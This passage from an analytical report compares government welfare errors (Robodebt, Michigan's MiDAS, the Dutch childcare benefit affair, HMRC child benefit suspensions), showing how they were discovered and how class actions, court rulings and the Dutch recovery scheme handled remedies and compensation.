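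HMRC stopped each family's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and by the end of October it had opened 23,794. Staff made every suspension by hand, so HMRC maintains that it did not use automated decision-making. The manual step made little difference to the families because staff had no independent evidence with which to question the match. HMRC's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that about 14,400 of the 23,700 claimants in closed cases had been eligible all along (Marks, 2026). In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 had been eligible.

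Formal complaints did not reveal the problem. HMRC told the National Audit Office that complaints about child benefit as a whole had not increased, and by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 people. But many claimants phoned HMRC about the exercise. In the week of 15 September it handled 132 of these calls, about 4 for every 100 open enquiries. Two weeks later it handled 1,131, or 13 for every 100, and the number kept rising. By February it had handled over 22,500, nearly one for every enquiry.

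HMRC recognised the problem around mid-October, when reporters and members of parliament were also raising it. It opened almost 14,000 more enquiries, over half of the total, in the three weeks after the jump in calls. The jump was a less obvious warning then than it is in hindsight, because the call rate had briefly reached 10 per 100 in August, when fewer than 900 enquiries were open. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new enquiries. It brought back a simpler payroll check, let people confirm by telephone that they still lived in the UK, and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments.

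The error lasted about three months, and HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble. This was partly because HMRC used the harsh method of suspending payments before families had confirmed their eligibility. HMRC argued in an internal document that suspending payments first would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. The volume of calls from families exposed the mistake. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it gave people a month to respond before it stopped any payments.

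### Six errors compared

The table lists these cases alongside Robodebt and the Dutch affair. "Found by" means whoever first revealed the error, who was often not the person or body that ended it.

| System | Error | People affected | Duration | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income apportionment, Australia | Counted pay in the wrong fortnight | About 100,000 files possibly affected | About 2003 to December 2020 | Complaint (tribunal appeals), then journalists |
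| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a partial shortfall | 43,753 parents recognised as harmed by the end of 2025 | 2009 to October 2019 | Complaint (a lawyer's, to the ombudsman), then journalists |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Automatic fraud findings and averaged quarterly wages | About 20,000 accused falsely by the program alone | October 2013 to August 2015 | Complaint (appeals) and journalists |
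| Robodebt, Australia | Spread yearly income evenly over fortnights | 526,000 | 2015 to November 2019 | Internal staff (lawyers, before it began), then complaint (tribunal appeals) |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | Cancelled payments without considering whether to do so | 964 | April 2022 to July 2024 | The department's outside lawyers |
| Child benefit, United Kingdom | Relied on flight records without a payroll check | About 14,400 eligible claimants | August to October 2025 | Complaint (telephone calls), journalists and members of parliament |

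How long the errors lasted seems to have depended less on their size than on whether the people affected could see the mistake for themselves. Robodebt affected more than 30 times as many people as the British error, yet it ran about 16 times as long. A mother in Belfast knows that she has not emigrated, and when her benefit stops she has an urgent reason to call. The Michigan worker also knew that she had not committed fraud, and a relatively large share of the accused appealed. But a job seeker who had missed three appointments got a letter that was accurate as far as it went, and she could not see that the officer had skipped a step the law required.

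When the people affected could not see an error of law, it went unnoticed until a lawyer found it. Tribunal members and outside advisers found the errors in apportionment and job-seeker cancellations by comparing what the agency did with the words of the Act. This comparison was possible from the first day, but it happened late because nobody had the job of making it. In the cancellation case, the lawyers who found the error were not looking for it.

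Outside audits did not find the error first in any of the six cases. Michigan's auditor general and the British National Audit Office published their findings after the agencies had stopped the practice. The Australian ombudsman's findings on income apportionment and the job-seeker cancellations also came afterward. These reports still helped measure and explain the damage. The ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt came out while that scheme was running but did not expose the error. The best evidence here that routine checking can find repeated errors comes from DEWR, which discovered its smaller software errors when staff compared the software with the rules instead of rereading decisions.

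Three of the errors happened because agencies did without evidence that was hard to collect. Michigan needed weekly wage figures from employers, Robodebt needed fortnightly figures, and apportionment meant officials did not have to ask which days people had worked. HMRC is a partial exception because it already held the payroll records and lacked only staff who could read them.

### Did the Robodebt inquiry make a difference?

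Of these errors, only the British one began after the Royal Commission reported in July 2023. The inquiry did not cover Britain, so we can learn little about its influence from how quickly that error was found. The best Australian test is the job-seeker cancellations, which began before the report and became known two months after it.

DEWR stopped those cancellations faster than the older departments had stopped Robodebt. Robodebt continued for 32 months after Carney's first ruling and 15 months after Clayton Utz's draft advice. DEWR stopped the cancellations almost ten months after the first warning and about four months after the draft advice it received. The improvement is smaller than these figures suggest, because the cancellations affected fewer than a thousand people and pausing them cost the government little. DEWR also kept quiet about the pause and took almost five months to brief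 the ombudsman.

The Royal Commission delayed one reform. In 2022 parliament had required DEWR's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, transparency and privacy for people who use digital employment services. After the Royal Commission, the secretary postponed the framework to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. The ombudsman thought it would have been much better to have something in place and revise it later. Consultations on the framework were still to come in August 2026, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* by Duggan, who by then headed the department.

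The ombudsman's own conduct changed more clearly. In 2017 the office left legality out of its Robodebt report. In 2023 it published a finding that income apportionment had been unlawful, and in 2025 it found that the agencies' cancellations were contrary to law. This time ministers could not cite its reports as proof that the systems were sound.

### The errors missing from the table

A list of known errors leaves out those nobody has found, which probably differ from the rest, so it can make discovery look faster than it is. Suppose 100 conspicuous errors and 100 inconspicuous ones begin in the same year. Each year people discover 90 per cent of the remaining conspicuous errors and 10 per cent of the remaining inconspicuous ones. After five years the list contains practically all of the conspicuous errors and 41 of the inconspicuous ones. People found 100 errors in the first year, which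 is 71 per cent of the 141 on the list but only half of all 200. The 59 undiscovered errors are still occurring.

The same bias affects the table, which may make complaints look more effective than they are, because an error that produces no complaints is less likely to reach an ombudsman's report. The durations of the known cases probably understate how long errors usually last. Income apportionment ran for 17 years before it became public, and the 88 job seekers affected by DEWR's fourth software fault might never have learned of it if staff had not gone through the rules.

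In the job-seeker case, outside advisers compared the system's written rule with the statute. A trained model has no written rule that a lawyer could check this way, so its errors are especially likely to be missing from the known cases.

A known error can have victims who are never counted. Under HMRC's procedure, anyone who did not answer its letter lost the benefit, so the 9,300 claimants it classed as ineligible may include families who were entitled to the money but never replied. That total had fallen from 9,600 since March, as people who challenged the decision sent in more evidence.

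## When does a court win stop the error for everyone?

Robodebt recipients won more than 400 tribunal appeals against averaged debts, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. The government abandoned the scheme within two months of accepting that it would lose in the Federal Court. The argument against averaging was the same in the tribunal and the Federal Court, so whether a win stops the error for everyone depends on more than the strength of the argument.

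### Wins that bind nobody else

A first-tier ruling does not bind later tribunal members, and the agency may keep applying its own reading of the law to everyone else. Sometimes the agency has a defensible reason, as in the Chaplin test case, where the High Court later agreed with the department.

The Robodebt officials had no such excuse. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court of Australia, who approved the most recent settlement with the scheme's victims, wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, "it certainly became clear by 2017".

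A court win stops an error for everyone only if the court's order covers everyone or the agency is willing to apply the ruling beyond the case. Even a binding judgment depends on someone carrying it out. When one of the Dutch CAF 11 families won in the highest administrative court, the department merely reassessed the others one at a time.

### Why it pays to pay off one claimant

An agency can also prevent the ruling by giving the claimant what she wants. Marc Galanter's *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why this works by distinguishing "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases. A one-shotter wants the best result in her own case, while a repeat player also cares about the rule that will govern its later cases. It can therefore settle the cases it expects to lose and take the promising ones to judgment. The published rulings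 will then tend to favour the repeat player, even if every judge is fair.

A welfare department is a repeat player in almost every case it fights, so it can gain by settling one claim to avoid a ruling that affects the rest. In the Robodebt case, the Federal Court of Australia put the money collected on unlawful debts at about A$751 million, from about 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,970 each. Suppose the department saw a 1 in 100 chance that a judge would rule against averaging, and that such a ruling would oblige it to refund everyone. Letting a single case go to judgment would then have an expected cost of about A$7.5 million. The department would save money by settling with that claimant, even for 3,800 times the A$1,970 she was owed.

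The claimant also has reason to accept a refund. Once she has her money back, she gains nothing more by winning, and carrying on exposes her to legal costs. Only somebody who cares about the other people affected would refuse the refund, as McNair did.

The department's tactic of paying off claimants one by one fails when too many people sue, or when news of a payment brings in more claimants. Robodebt had one tribunal case for every 2,000 debts, so this was unlikely to happen.

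### How a class action changes the calculation

A class action is one lawsuit that decides the claims of a group with a common grievance. In Australia, a few named applicants sue on behalf of everyone who fits the group's description. The other members do not have to sign up or even know about the case. The court answers the questions that all the claims share, and the result binds everyone who has not opted out.

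The government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, the lead applicant against Robodebt, for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Refunding her could not have ended the case, because under section 33V of the Federal Court of Australia Act the parties cannot settle or discontinue a class action without the court's approval. The judge considers whether the settlement is a fair compromise between the two sides and whether it treats group members fairly in relation to one another. Judges accept that a range of settlements is usually reasonable, and they do not second-guess the lawyers' tactics within that range.

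The class action also spreads the cost. The government agreed to pay A$13.5 million for the lawyers' work on the Robodebt class action and the later appeal. That is far too much to spend on recovering A$2,000, but it comes to A$108 each for the roughly 125,000 people who registered for the second settlement. Omni Bridgeway, a commercial litigation funder, helped fund the appeal and received A$35 million out of the compensation.

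This procedure works unusually well when one rule caused every mistake. Everyone harmed then shares the question of whether the rule was lawful, and answering it decides nearly the whole case, whereas people wronged by scattered errors would have almost no question in common. The agency's own database shows how much each person paid.

The database cannot show how the debt affected each person. One recipient repaid the money and forgot about it, while another fell behind on her rent and became ill. The same error had different consequences, and the second Robodebt settlement had to deal with them separately.

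### The settlement of 2021

Prygodicz and the other applicants sued on 19 November 2019, the day the government abandoned the scheme. They claimed negligence and unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. They later sought extra damages, alleging that the government had known it was acting unlawfully.

The case never went to judgment. In June 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the money was interest for people the government had already promised to refund. The government also undertook not to raise or recover invalid debts from some group members, and consented to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid. That undertaking was the closest thing to a system-level remedy in the litigation,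 but the scheme had stopped 19 months earlier.

The class had 648,000 members, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). The A$1.2 billion in the headline includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as the A$112 million settlement. Only members who had paid money towards an averaged debt received a share of the settlement. If the whole A$112 million had gone to the 381,000 people the government had collected money from, each would have received less than A$300. About 680 members objected to the deal, and Murphy gave them a chance to leave the class and sue on their own.

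Murphy was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He remarked that bungling is usually a likelier explanation than a conspiracy. His view was reasonable on the evidence he had, but the documents that might have changed his mind were still in government files.

### The settlement of 2026

The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the class's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against Murphy's approval long after the deadline. They argued that a judge who had seen the new evidence could not have found that A$112 million was within the reasonable range.

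They also wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office over the conduct of five senior officials in the two departments. Misfeasance is hard to prove. A claimant has to show that an official exceeded their powers while purporting to carry out public duties, and that this caused harm. The official must also have known that the act was unlawful and would cause harm, or have been recklessly indifferent to both. Beach thought the government's liability for the officials' conduct would not have been difficult to establish, and that a trial would have been mainly about each official's state of mind.

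Three appeal judges were due to hear Knox and Mandell over four days in August 2025, but the two sides reached a deal through a mediator in July, so no trial took place. For the second time, the government paid a very large group before a court could rule on what its officials had known. Unlike the cancellation of Masterton's debt, this deal cost the government a lot, had public terms and needed a judge's approval.

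On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 approval, as both sides wanted, and approved the new settlement of up to A$548.5 million. It consists of A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for the applicants' legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the payment scheme. People keep what they received under the first settlement.

Members can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. The fixed payments depend on what happened to the debt:

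| Group | Fixed payment |
|---|---|
| Debt based wholly on averaging, and the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750, no evidence needed |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the government had collected more than the new amount | A$1,750, no evidence needed |
| Debt based at least partly on averaging, and the government collected none of it | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |
| Averaged debt later recalculated, and the new amount was at least what the government had collected | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |
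| Debt based on income details that the person sent in after a Robodebt letter | None |
| People close to a member whose death a Robodebt contributed to, and who developed a psychiatric illness as a result | Individual assessment only |

Beach allowed the applicants to add the last group because many deaths connected to a Robodebt had been documented, and the bereaved had no claim under the original lawsuit.

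An individual assessment takes longer and can yield far more. It covers financial loss, plus up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm that followed from a financial loss or physical injury. If the assessed claims exceed the money left after the fixed payments, every assessed payment is cut by the same percentage. Beach expected any cut to be small, which the figures support. About A$440 million remains after the funder's commission and a few smaller deductions. If all 125,000 registered people took the higher fixed payment, it would cost about A$219 million, leaving about the same amount for people with larger losses.

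The figure of 125,000, from SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), is less than a third of the 433,000 people against whom, by the court's count, the government had unlawfully claimed debts. The class action included everyone automatically, but members had to register to be paid. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, after which they would lose the right to claim, although Beach later admitted people who registered by 15 May. He also readmitted 531 people who had once opted out. Any money the claimants do not use goes back to the government.

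Payment is slow. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the period for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones. Someone who received a Robodebt letter in 2015 and chooses an individual assessment could still be waiting for payment 13 years later.

Ministers announced in September 2026 that recipients would keep the full amount, tax-free, but Parliament has so far enacted only part of this. According to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), the law that took effect that month exempts the payments from the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, and from rules that let the government recover benefits out of compensation. The Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax, recovery arrangements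 and income* gives the end of the 2026–27 financial year as the target for the income tax exemption. Recipients on benefits must still report changes in their bank balances and assets, so a payment kept in savings could affect what they receive.

SBS News puts the scheme's cost to the government, after the class actions, at more than A$2.4 billion. The unlawful debts (A$1.763 billion) and the two settlements total about A$2.42 billion, so nearly three-quarters of that seems to be money the government should never have claimed, and the rest is compensation.

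### Two lawsuits in Michigan

The people whom MiDAS falsely accused of fraud had an equally strong common question, but far fewer of them benefited. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015, the year the agency stopped its automatic fraud findings. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay US$20 million (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud*, 2022). A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and the department promised payment within weeks (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

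Just over 3,000 people were to share the settlement, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations by the program alone, so the settlement reached roughly one person in seven. The agency reversed its findings against some of the others after rechecking its files, but a reversal does not compensate them for years spent accused of fraud.

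The gap came from a rule about who could belong to the class, not from the merits of the case. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge, Douglas Shapiro, congratulating the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for everyone they could properly represent under the limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court. Who was paid therefore depended more on that rule than on the program's error.

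Another group of claimants sued the software companies and two officials in federal court. Their case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2023), was still before the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals in June 2023, almost eight years after the automatic findings had ended.

In a later Michigan case, Judge Brock Swartzle ordered the state's unemployment agency to stop collecting certain overpayments while the lawsuit continued. The case concerned unemployment benefit claims from March 2020 onwards that the agency later decided had been overpaid. Swartzle lifted the order in May 2025, when he approved a US$55 million settlement for more than 23,000 workers. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic era lawsuit* (2025) also credits the case with prompting plainer instructions, coaching sessions for claimants and better technology.

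A court order that pauses collection matters because a person who cannot pay her rent this month gets little help from a cheque in eight years. If the agency turns out to be right, it can resume collecting and has lost only time. An early pause would have spared people Robodebt repayments while the lawyers argued about income averaging.

### Whose injury counts

American federal courts hear a claim only from a person with standing, which requires a concrete injury of her own. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a case in which software had made the same kind of error about thousands of people. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert for customers whose names matched those on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its software compared only first and last names, so it flagged innocent people. A class of 8,185 of them sued.

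The court held that only 1,853 people could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The same crude comparison had put the same kind of alert in the files of the other 6,332, but the majority saw no concrete injury as long as nobody outside the company had read it. This makes some sense, since a false entry that nobody reads does little damage. But the people likely to be harmed next have the best reason to get the software fixed, and the ruling makes it harder for them to sue.

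Metcalf and colleagues found that American courts often do not recognise harms caused by computer systems as injuries. They also point out that because a company can be liable for dangers it knew about, it may prefer not to study how its system affects people, which leaves claimants without documents to prove an injury.

Standing is another obstacle when many agencies make the same mistake. A Michigan landowner named Fox owed about US$3,000 in property tax. Gratiot County took his land, sold it for more than US$25,000 and kept the difference. According to Justia's *Fox v. Saginaw County, Michigan* (2023), he sued his own county and 26 others that he believed did the same. The trial court let him represent all the owners because the counties followed a common practice. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed. Inside Class Actions' *Sixth Circuit Rejects Juridical Link Exception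 to Standing in Class Actions* (2023) explains that a claimant cannot "piggyback" on injuries that other defendants caused to other people.

Fox's case did not involve software, but the ruling matters for software sold to many customers. Under this ruling, if 27 counties bought the same faulty program, a person wronged by one of them could not sue the other 26. She would have to find a fellow claimant in each county or sue the company that made the program, as the claimants in the federal MiDAS case did.

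Private companies can also keep a class from forming. Many standard contracts require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator one at a time, and the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). People who claim state benefits sign no such contract, so these clauses mainly protect lenders, employers and other businesses. The calculation that favoured the Robodebt department then favours these businesses too, because each customer has to bring a claim alone.

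### What should the court order?

When a claimant wins, the judge must still decide what to do about everybody else. For some years, American judges often blocked federal policies nationwide at the request of a few plaintiffs. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that these universal injunctions probably exceed the powers Congress has given the federal courts. A judge may give the plaintiffs complete relief, but may not protect people outside the case merely because the policy wrongs them too. The Court left class actions available and did not decide whether judges may still annul an agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on federal agencies.

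Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that annulling a faulty rule, which American lawyers call vacatur, may be a bad remedy when a system has decided masses of claims. Setting aside every decision could affect millions of people, including many whom the flaw never affected. The agency could not redo so many cases, and claimants would be left waiting. Caputo suggests that courts may often do better to send the matter back to the agency while leaving the decisions in force.

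In the earlier example of the agency with a million files, annulling everything would mean a million hours of work to correct 20,000 mistakes. Leaving everything in force would avoid that work, but 20,000 people would remain affected by the error until the agency acted. Caputo recognises this problem and accepts that annulment may be necessary if the system systematically refused benefits to people who were entitled to them. If the agency merely skipped a required procedure, making it go back and follow the procedure may be enough.

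His worry about limbo is a strong objection to annulling decisions about pensions and visas, but a weak one for debts and fines. If a court annuls a refusal or a grant of benefit, the claimant has no decision, and perhaps no money, until the agency decides again. If it annuls a demand for repayment, she owes nothing for the time being. Annulling every Robodebt would have left no recipient worse off, and the department that made the error would have had the work of reopening the cases.

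A court can also annul only the decisions that the error could have changed, if the agency can find them. When the system uses a fixed formula, finding them can be a simple database search, provided the agency has recorded which method produced each decision. The Robodebt department had not kept such a record. When the system uses a trained model, that record would not be enough, and the agency would have to correct the model and run it again to learn whose result changes.

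As a middle way, Caputo proposes targeted injunctions, which require an agency to fix a specific failure in how it built or uses a system without shutting the system down. For deeper problems, such as an agency that lacks the skill to supervise its software or depends too heavily on the company that sold it, he would let courts order structural remedies such as outside audits or changes in how the agency buys technology. Both kinds of order require the judge to know how the system works. Companies often object that this would reveal trade secrets, so Caputo proposes showing the material to the court and the claimant's experts in confidence. He argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights.

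The weakness of these proposals is that somebody has to check whether the agency obeys. A cancelled debt is easy to verify, because the person will notice if the letters keep coming. An order to repair a program is much harder to verify from outside. When DEWR's repairs to its job-seeker software introduced a new fault, the department's own staff had to find it. A judge who had closed the file once the agency reported the repair would never have learned of the fault.

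### Parliament can undo a win

A legislature can also undo a court win or prevent a possible one. In December 2025, before the High Court had decided the Chaplin case, Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* validated past decisions that used income apportionment, which the ombudsman had found unlawful.

One practical argument for validation is that the errors were often small and could go in either direction, and that recalculating 17 years of fortnights would have required evidence that hardly anyone still had. But validation also removes the threat of a large repayment, which gives agencies a reason to read their own statutes carefully. The Act excludes income averaging, so Robodebt does not get the same protection.

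## Can people harmed by the same error be repaid in bulk?

When an agency has taken money under a faulty rule, a program can calculate the refunds from the agency's payment records. The Australian government began repaying Robodebt recipients this way in 2020, without asking them to apply.

Payment records do not show how the demands affected people's lives, and the second Robodebt settlement had to deal with those effects separately. To compensate someone for a lost home, job or marriage, somebody has to find out what happened to them, decide how much of the harm the demand caused, and decide how much to award.

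The Dutch recovery operation, the government's programme for parents harmed by the all-or-nothing rule, has tried to do both for tens of thousands of families. Sandra Palmen, whose 2017 memo recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, now runs it as state secretary. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) contains her March 2026 answers to members of parliament, and the Ministerie van Financiën gives further figures in its progress report for late 2025.

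### A quick test and a flat €30,000

Parents had until the end of 2023 to register, and about 69,600 did. A new office, known by its Dutch initials UHT, first did a quick check of each parent's case. Parents who passed received €30,000, regardless of how much they had lost.

The quick test missed 14,805 parents whom UHT later recognised, about a third of the 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025. When members of parliament asked what this meant for the test's reliability, the government repeated the number without comment. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the test. More than two in five of those who failed and carried on turned out to have a valid claim, so some of those who gave up probably had one too, although people with weak claims are more likely to stop.

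The scheme was designed so that parents normally did not have to repay the money, even if a closer look cast doubt on their claim. A fast test that overpays some people and sends those who fail on for a fuller examination is a sensible way to get money out quickly, but it works less well when people take a failed test as a final answer.

The flat payment also saved less work than it might have. About 29,000 parents passed the quick test, but only 3,337 of them took the €30,000 and stopped there. The others had little reason to stop, because the full assessment could raise their payment but not lower it, and UHT accepts claims for additional damage only from parents who have been through it. When a flat sum is a minimum and people can seek more without risk, most cases still have to be decided individually.

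### The full assessment

In the full assessment, a personal case handler went through the department's systems year by year and asked the parent for her own account. If UHT recognised her, the handler apologised on behalf of the government and explained what had gone wrong in each year. Before refusing a claim for any year, UHT had to consult an independent committee. The committee disagreed with UHT in just over 3 per cent of cases in 2025, and UHT has always followed its advice.

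The payment followed a formula that gave a parent 25 per cent of the amount the department had wrongly denied her, as compensation for financial loss, plus €500 for distress for every half-year the problem had lasted. If the department had wrongly reclaimed €10,000 and the problem lasted ten years, she would be due €2,500 plus €10,000. Adding the original €10,000 would bring the total to €22,500, which is below the minimum of €30,000, so she would receive €30,000.

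The calculation included the half-years up to the date of UHT's decision, so each year of delay added €1,000. But a parent whose total was well below the minimum gained nothing from the delay.

| Amount granted | Parents, by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly €30,000, and the average was about €40,400. Members of parliament asked how often the payment exceeded the real damage. The government gave the distribution but no estimate. It could hardly have estimated the excess without assessing every parent's actual loss, which the minimum was meant to avoid. If parents on the minimum had been overpaid by an average of €7,500, as in the example, the total would have been about €200 million. But the example leaves out lost homes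 and jobs, and a parent who lost either may have received far too little.

At least 8,400 parents who already had their €30,000 went through the full assessment and got no more money. That is a cautious figure, calculated by assuming that every parent the quick test missed also ended up on the minimum. Parents also wanted more than money, though. In the third quarter of 2025 they gave the assessment an average mark of 7.1 out of 10 and their case handlers 8.2, and they praised the handlers as helpful and sympathetic. A bank transfer with a standard letter would have been much faster, but it would not have given parents anyone to listen to them.

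This attention took years and a large staff. UHT grew from the equivalent of 420 full-time workers in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025. At the end of 2022 it had assessed 20,435 of the 59,417 parents who had registered by then. By the end of 2025 it had assessed all but about 360 parents, many of whom it could not reach.

### Objections and missed deadlines

Assessing each case individually also leads to disputes that have to be handled individually. By the end of 2025 UHT had received 19,903 objections, nearly 14,000 of them against the outcome of the full assessment, and 8,703 were still open. Nearly half of the closed objections ended without a ruling, often because the parent and UHT had settled. UHT agreed wholly or partly with the parent in 37 per cent of the objections it ruled on, usually because of a calculation mistake or a year that nobody had assessed. Even careful review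 of each file therefore left many errors.

The objections included 277 from people who had no children or had never received childcare benefit. Open registration and a flat €30,000 payment will draw some claims like these, and each one takes up staff time.

Many objections go to an advisory committee, which took 21 weeks on average in late 2025. The law gives UHT 12 weeks for the whole decision, with one possible extension of six weeks. Parents rated the objection stage much lower than the assessment. In the last quarter of 2025, 41 per cent gave it a failing mark, and 47 per cent thought the final decision did justice to their situation.

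When UHT is late, a parent can send it a notice of default, which can entitle her to a penalty payment, and then ask a court to set a deadline. By the end of 2025, UHT had paid more than €59 million in penalties and had missed 14,083 (79 per cent) of the 17,937 deadlines set by courts. It usually met the deadlines for full assessments but not those for objections or additional damage.

UHT was already struggling to recruit senior lawyers, and a court order does not give it another one. To obey the order, it must take someone off the file of another parent, who may have waited just as long but has not sued. The parent who sues may move up the queue without making it any shorter. Judges were using an individual remedy against a delay that nearly everyone shared, and they faced the same limits as the tribunal members who had cancelled Robodebts one at a time.

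### Fixed prices for lost homes and jobs

The formula in the full assessment does not include what a parent lost because of the demand, so she has to claim those losses separately as additional damage. At first a committee of experts examined these claims one by one. It gave about 550 opinions in 2025, while about 9,000 parents were waiting. At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken more than 16 years.

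In January 2025 a commission led by Van Dam advised the government to use fixed amounts instead. There is now a standard amount for a home or a job lost because of the demands, and an offer adds up the amounts for everything that happened to the parent. Parents can get a settlement offer through either of two routes, which use the same list of amounts. One is SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up. (Gelijk)waardig Herstel describes how a parent there first records her story with the help of trained volunteers, and an analyst then works out the damage. The other is MijnHerstel ("My Recovery"), an online service opened in December 2025, where parents enter their losses themselves, preferably with a lawyer or someone they trust.

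Palmen set out the rules in a letter to parliament of 17 March, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). A parent has to make it plausible that an event happened but does not need proof. She also does not normally have to show that the benefit department caused the event, because both routes presume it did. This removes the hardest question in an individual claim. A marriage, for example, can fail for many reasons, and nobody could establish ten years later how much a tax demand contributed.

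The presumption is less convincing for parents who repaid little. If a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, or the department soon corrected the mistake, the routes do not automatically assume that her later troubles came from the demand. SGH had judged these cases by hand, and MijnHerstel could not yet handle them. Under the new approach, the presumption applies if the department stopped her benefit while she was still using childcare, if restoring her entitlement took at least 12 months, or if her income was at or below subsistence level. Staff can check these conditions quickly, and only parents who meet none of them have to explain how a small sum caused so much harm.

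Parents whose losses do not fit the list can ask for an individual calculation instead. This suits people with high medical costs, a bankrupt business or an unusually high lost salary. But it takes longer, it can produce a lower figure, and parents who choose it cannot go back to the fixed offer. By contrast, parents could keep the €30,000 minimum while they tried for more. The risk of ending up with less should discourage parents who have little to gain, but it may also put off some who have large losses and are reluctant to fight the government again.

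SGH's fixed-price settlements have averaged about €76,000, after deducting any surplus left from the €30,000. In a smaller scheme where parents negotiated individual settlements, the average was €100,070 but the median was only €74,480. The two groups of parents differ, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that fixed prices come close to the right amount for a typical family and fall short mainly for a few with very large losses.

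Standard prices have not made the process fast, because a parent still has to tell her story. The budget for 2025 assumed 14,000 SGH settlements, but the foundation completed about 1,300. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH was closing about 300 cases a month and needed to close at least 675 for the government to meet its goal of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. The online route avoids the long conversations but started slowly. By 1 March 2026, 1,069 parents had chosen it and 130 had submitted their losses.

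On 2 December 2026 the Council of State (Raad van State), the highest court for benefit disputes, ruled on these delays. According to its *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen op aanvragen* (2026), about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual damage, and the benefits department was working on only 2,770 of the claims in mid-August. The department could not tell the judges how long a claim generally takes. The court therefore applied the statutory two-week deadline, which it knew was unrealistic, and set the penalty for missing it at zero until June 2027. It thought a penalty would certainly not speed up decisions and would even be counterproductive. It also acknowledged that parents need effective legal protection and that its ruling is in tension with that need.

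A district court had refused in July to remove the penalty. Its concern was fair, because without a penalty a parent has hardly any way to put pressure on the department. Judging by the 14,083 missed deadlines, though, the Council of State is right that such pressure does little when the delay affects everyone.

### Payments that needed no application

Other parts of the recovery operation went much faster because they depended only on facts already in government records. Children of recognised parents receive up to €10,000, depending on their age on 1 July 2023. By the end of 2025 UHT had sent decisions to 121,311 of the 122,715 children it knew of and had paid 115,368 of them. Most of the remaining problems were practical, such as a missing address or uncertainty about who had custody.

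A child's age does not show how badly they suffered. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague published a ruling on the children of one mother from whom the department had reclaimed large sums over eight years. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* reports that the state relied on the payment the children had already received. The court held that the benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not her children. But it found that the state should have considered the children's interests, because it could foresee that the demands would push the family into serious financial trouble. The court has not yet decided what the damage was. It stressed that the case was exceptional and that the ruling does not make the state liable to every child. Other families who faced large demands for years may now make the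 same argument, but each would have to prove how bad things were at home.

UHT also pays people whom officials wrongly labelled as guilty of intent or gross negligence over housing, healthcare or child-related benefits. It has their names, so they don't have to apply. About 4,800 people have received money on that ground.

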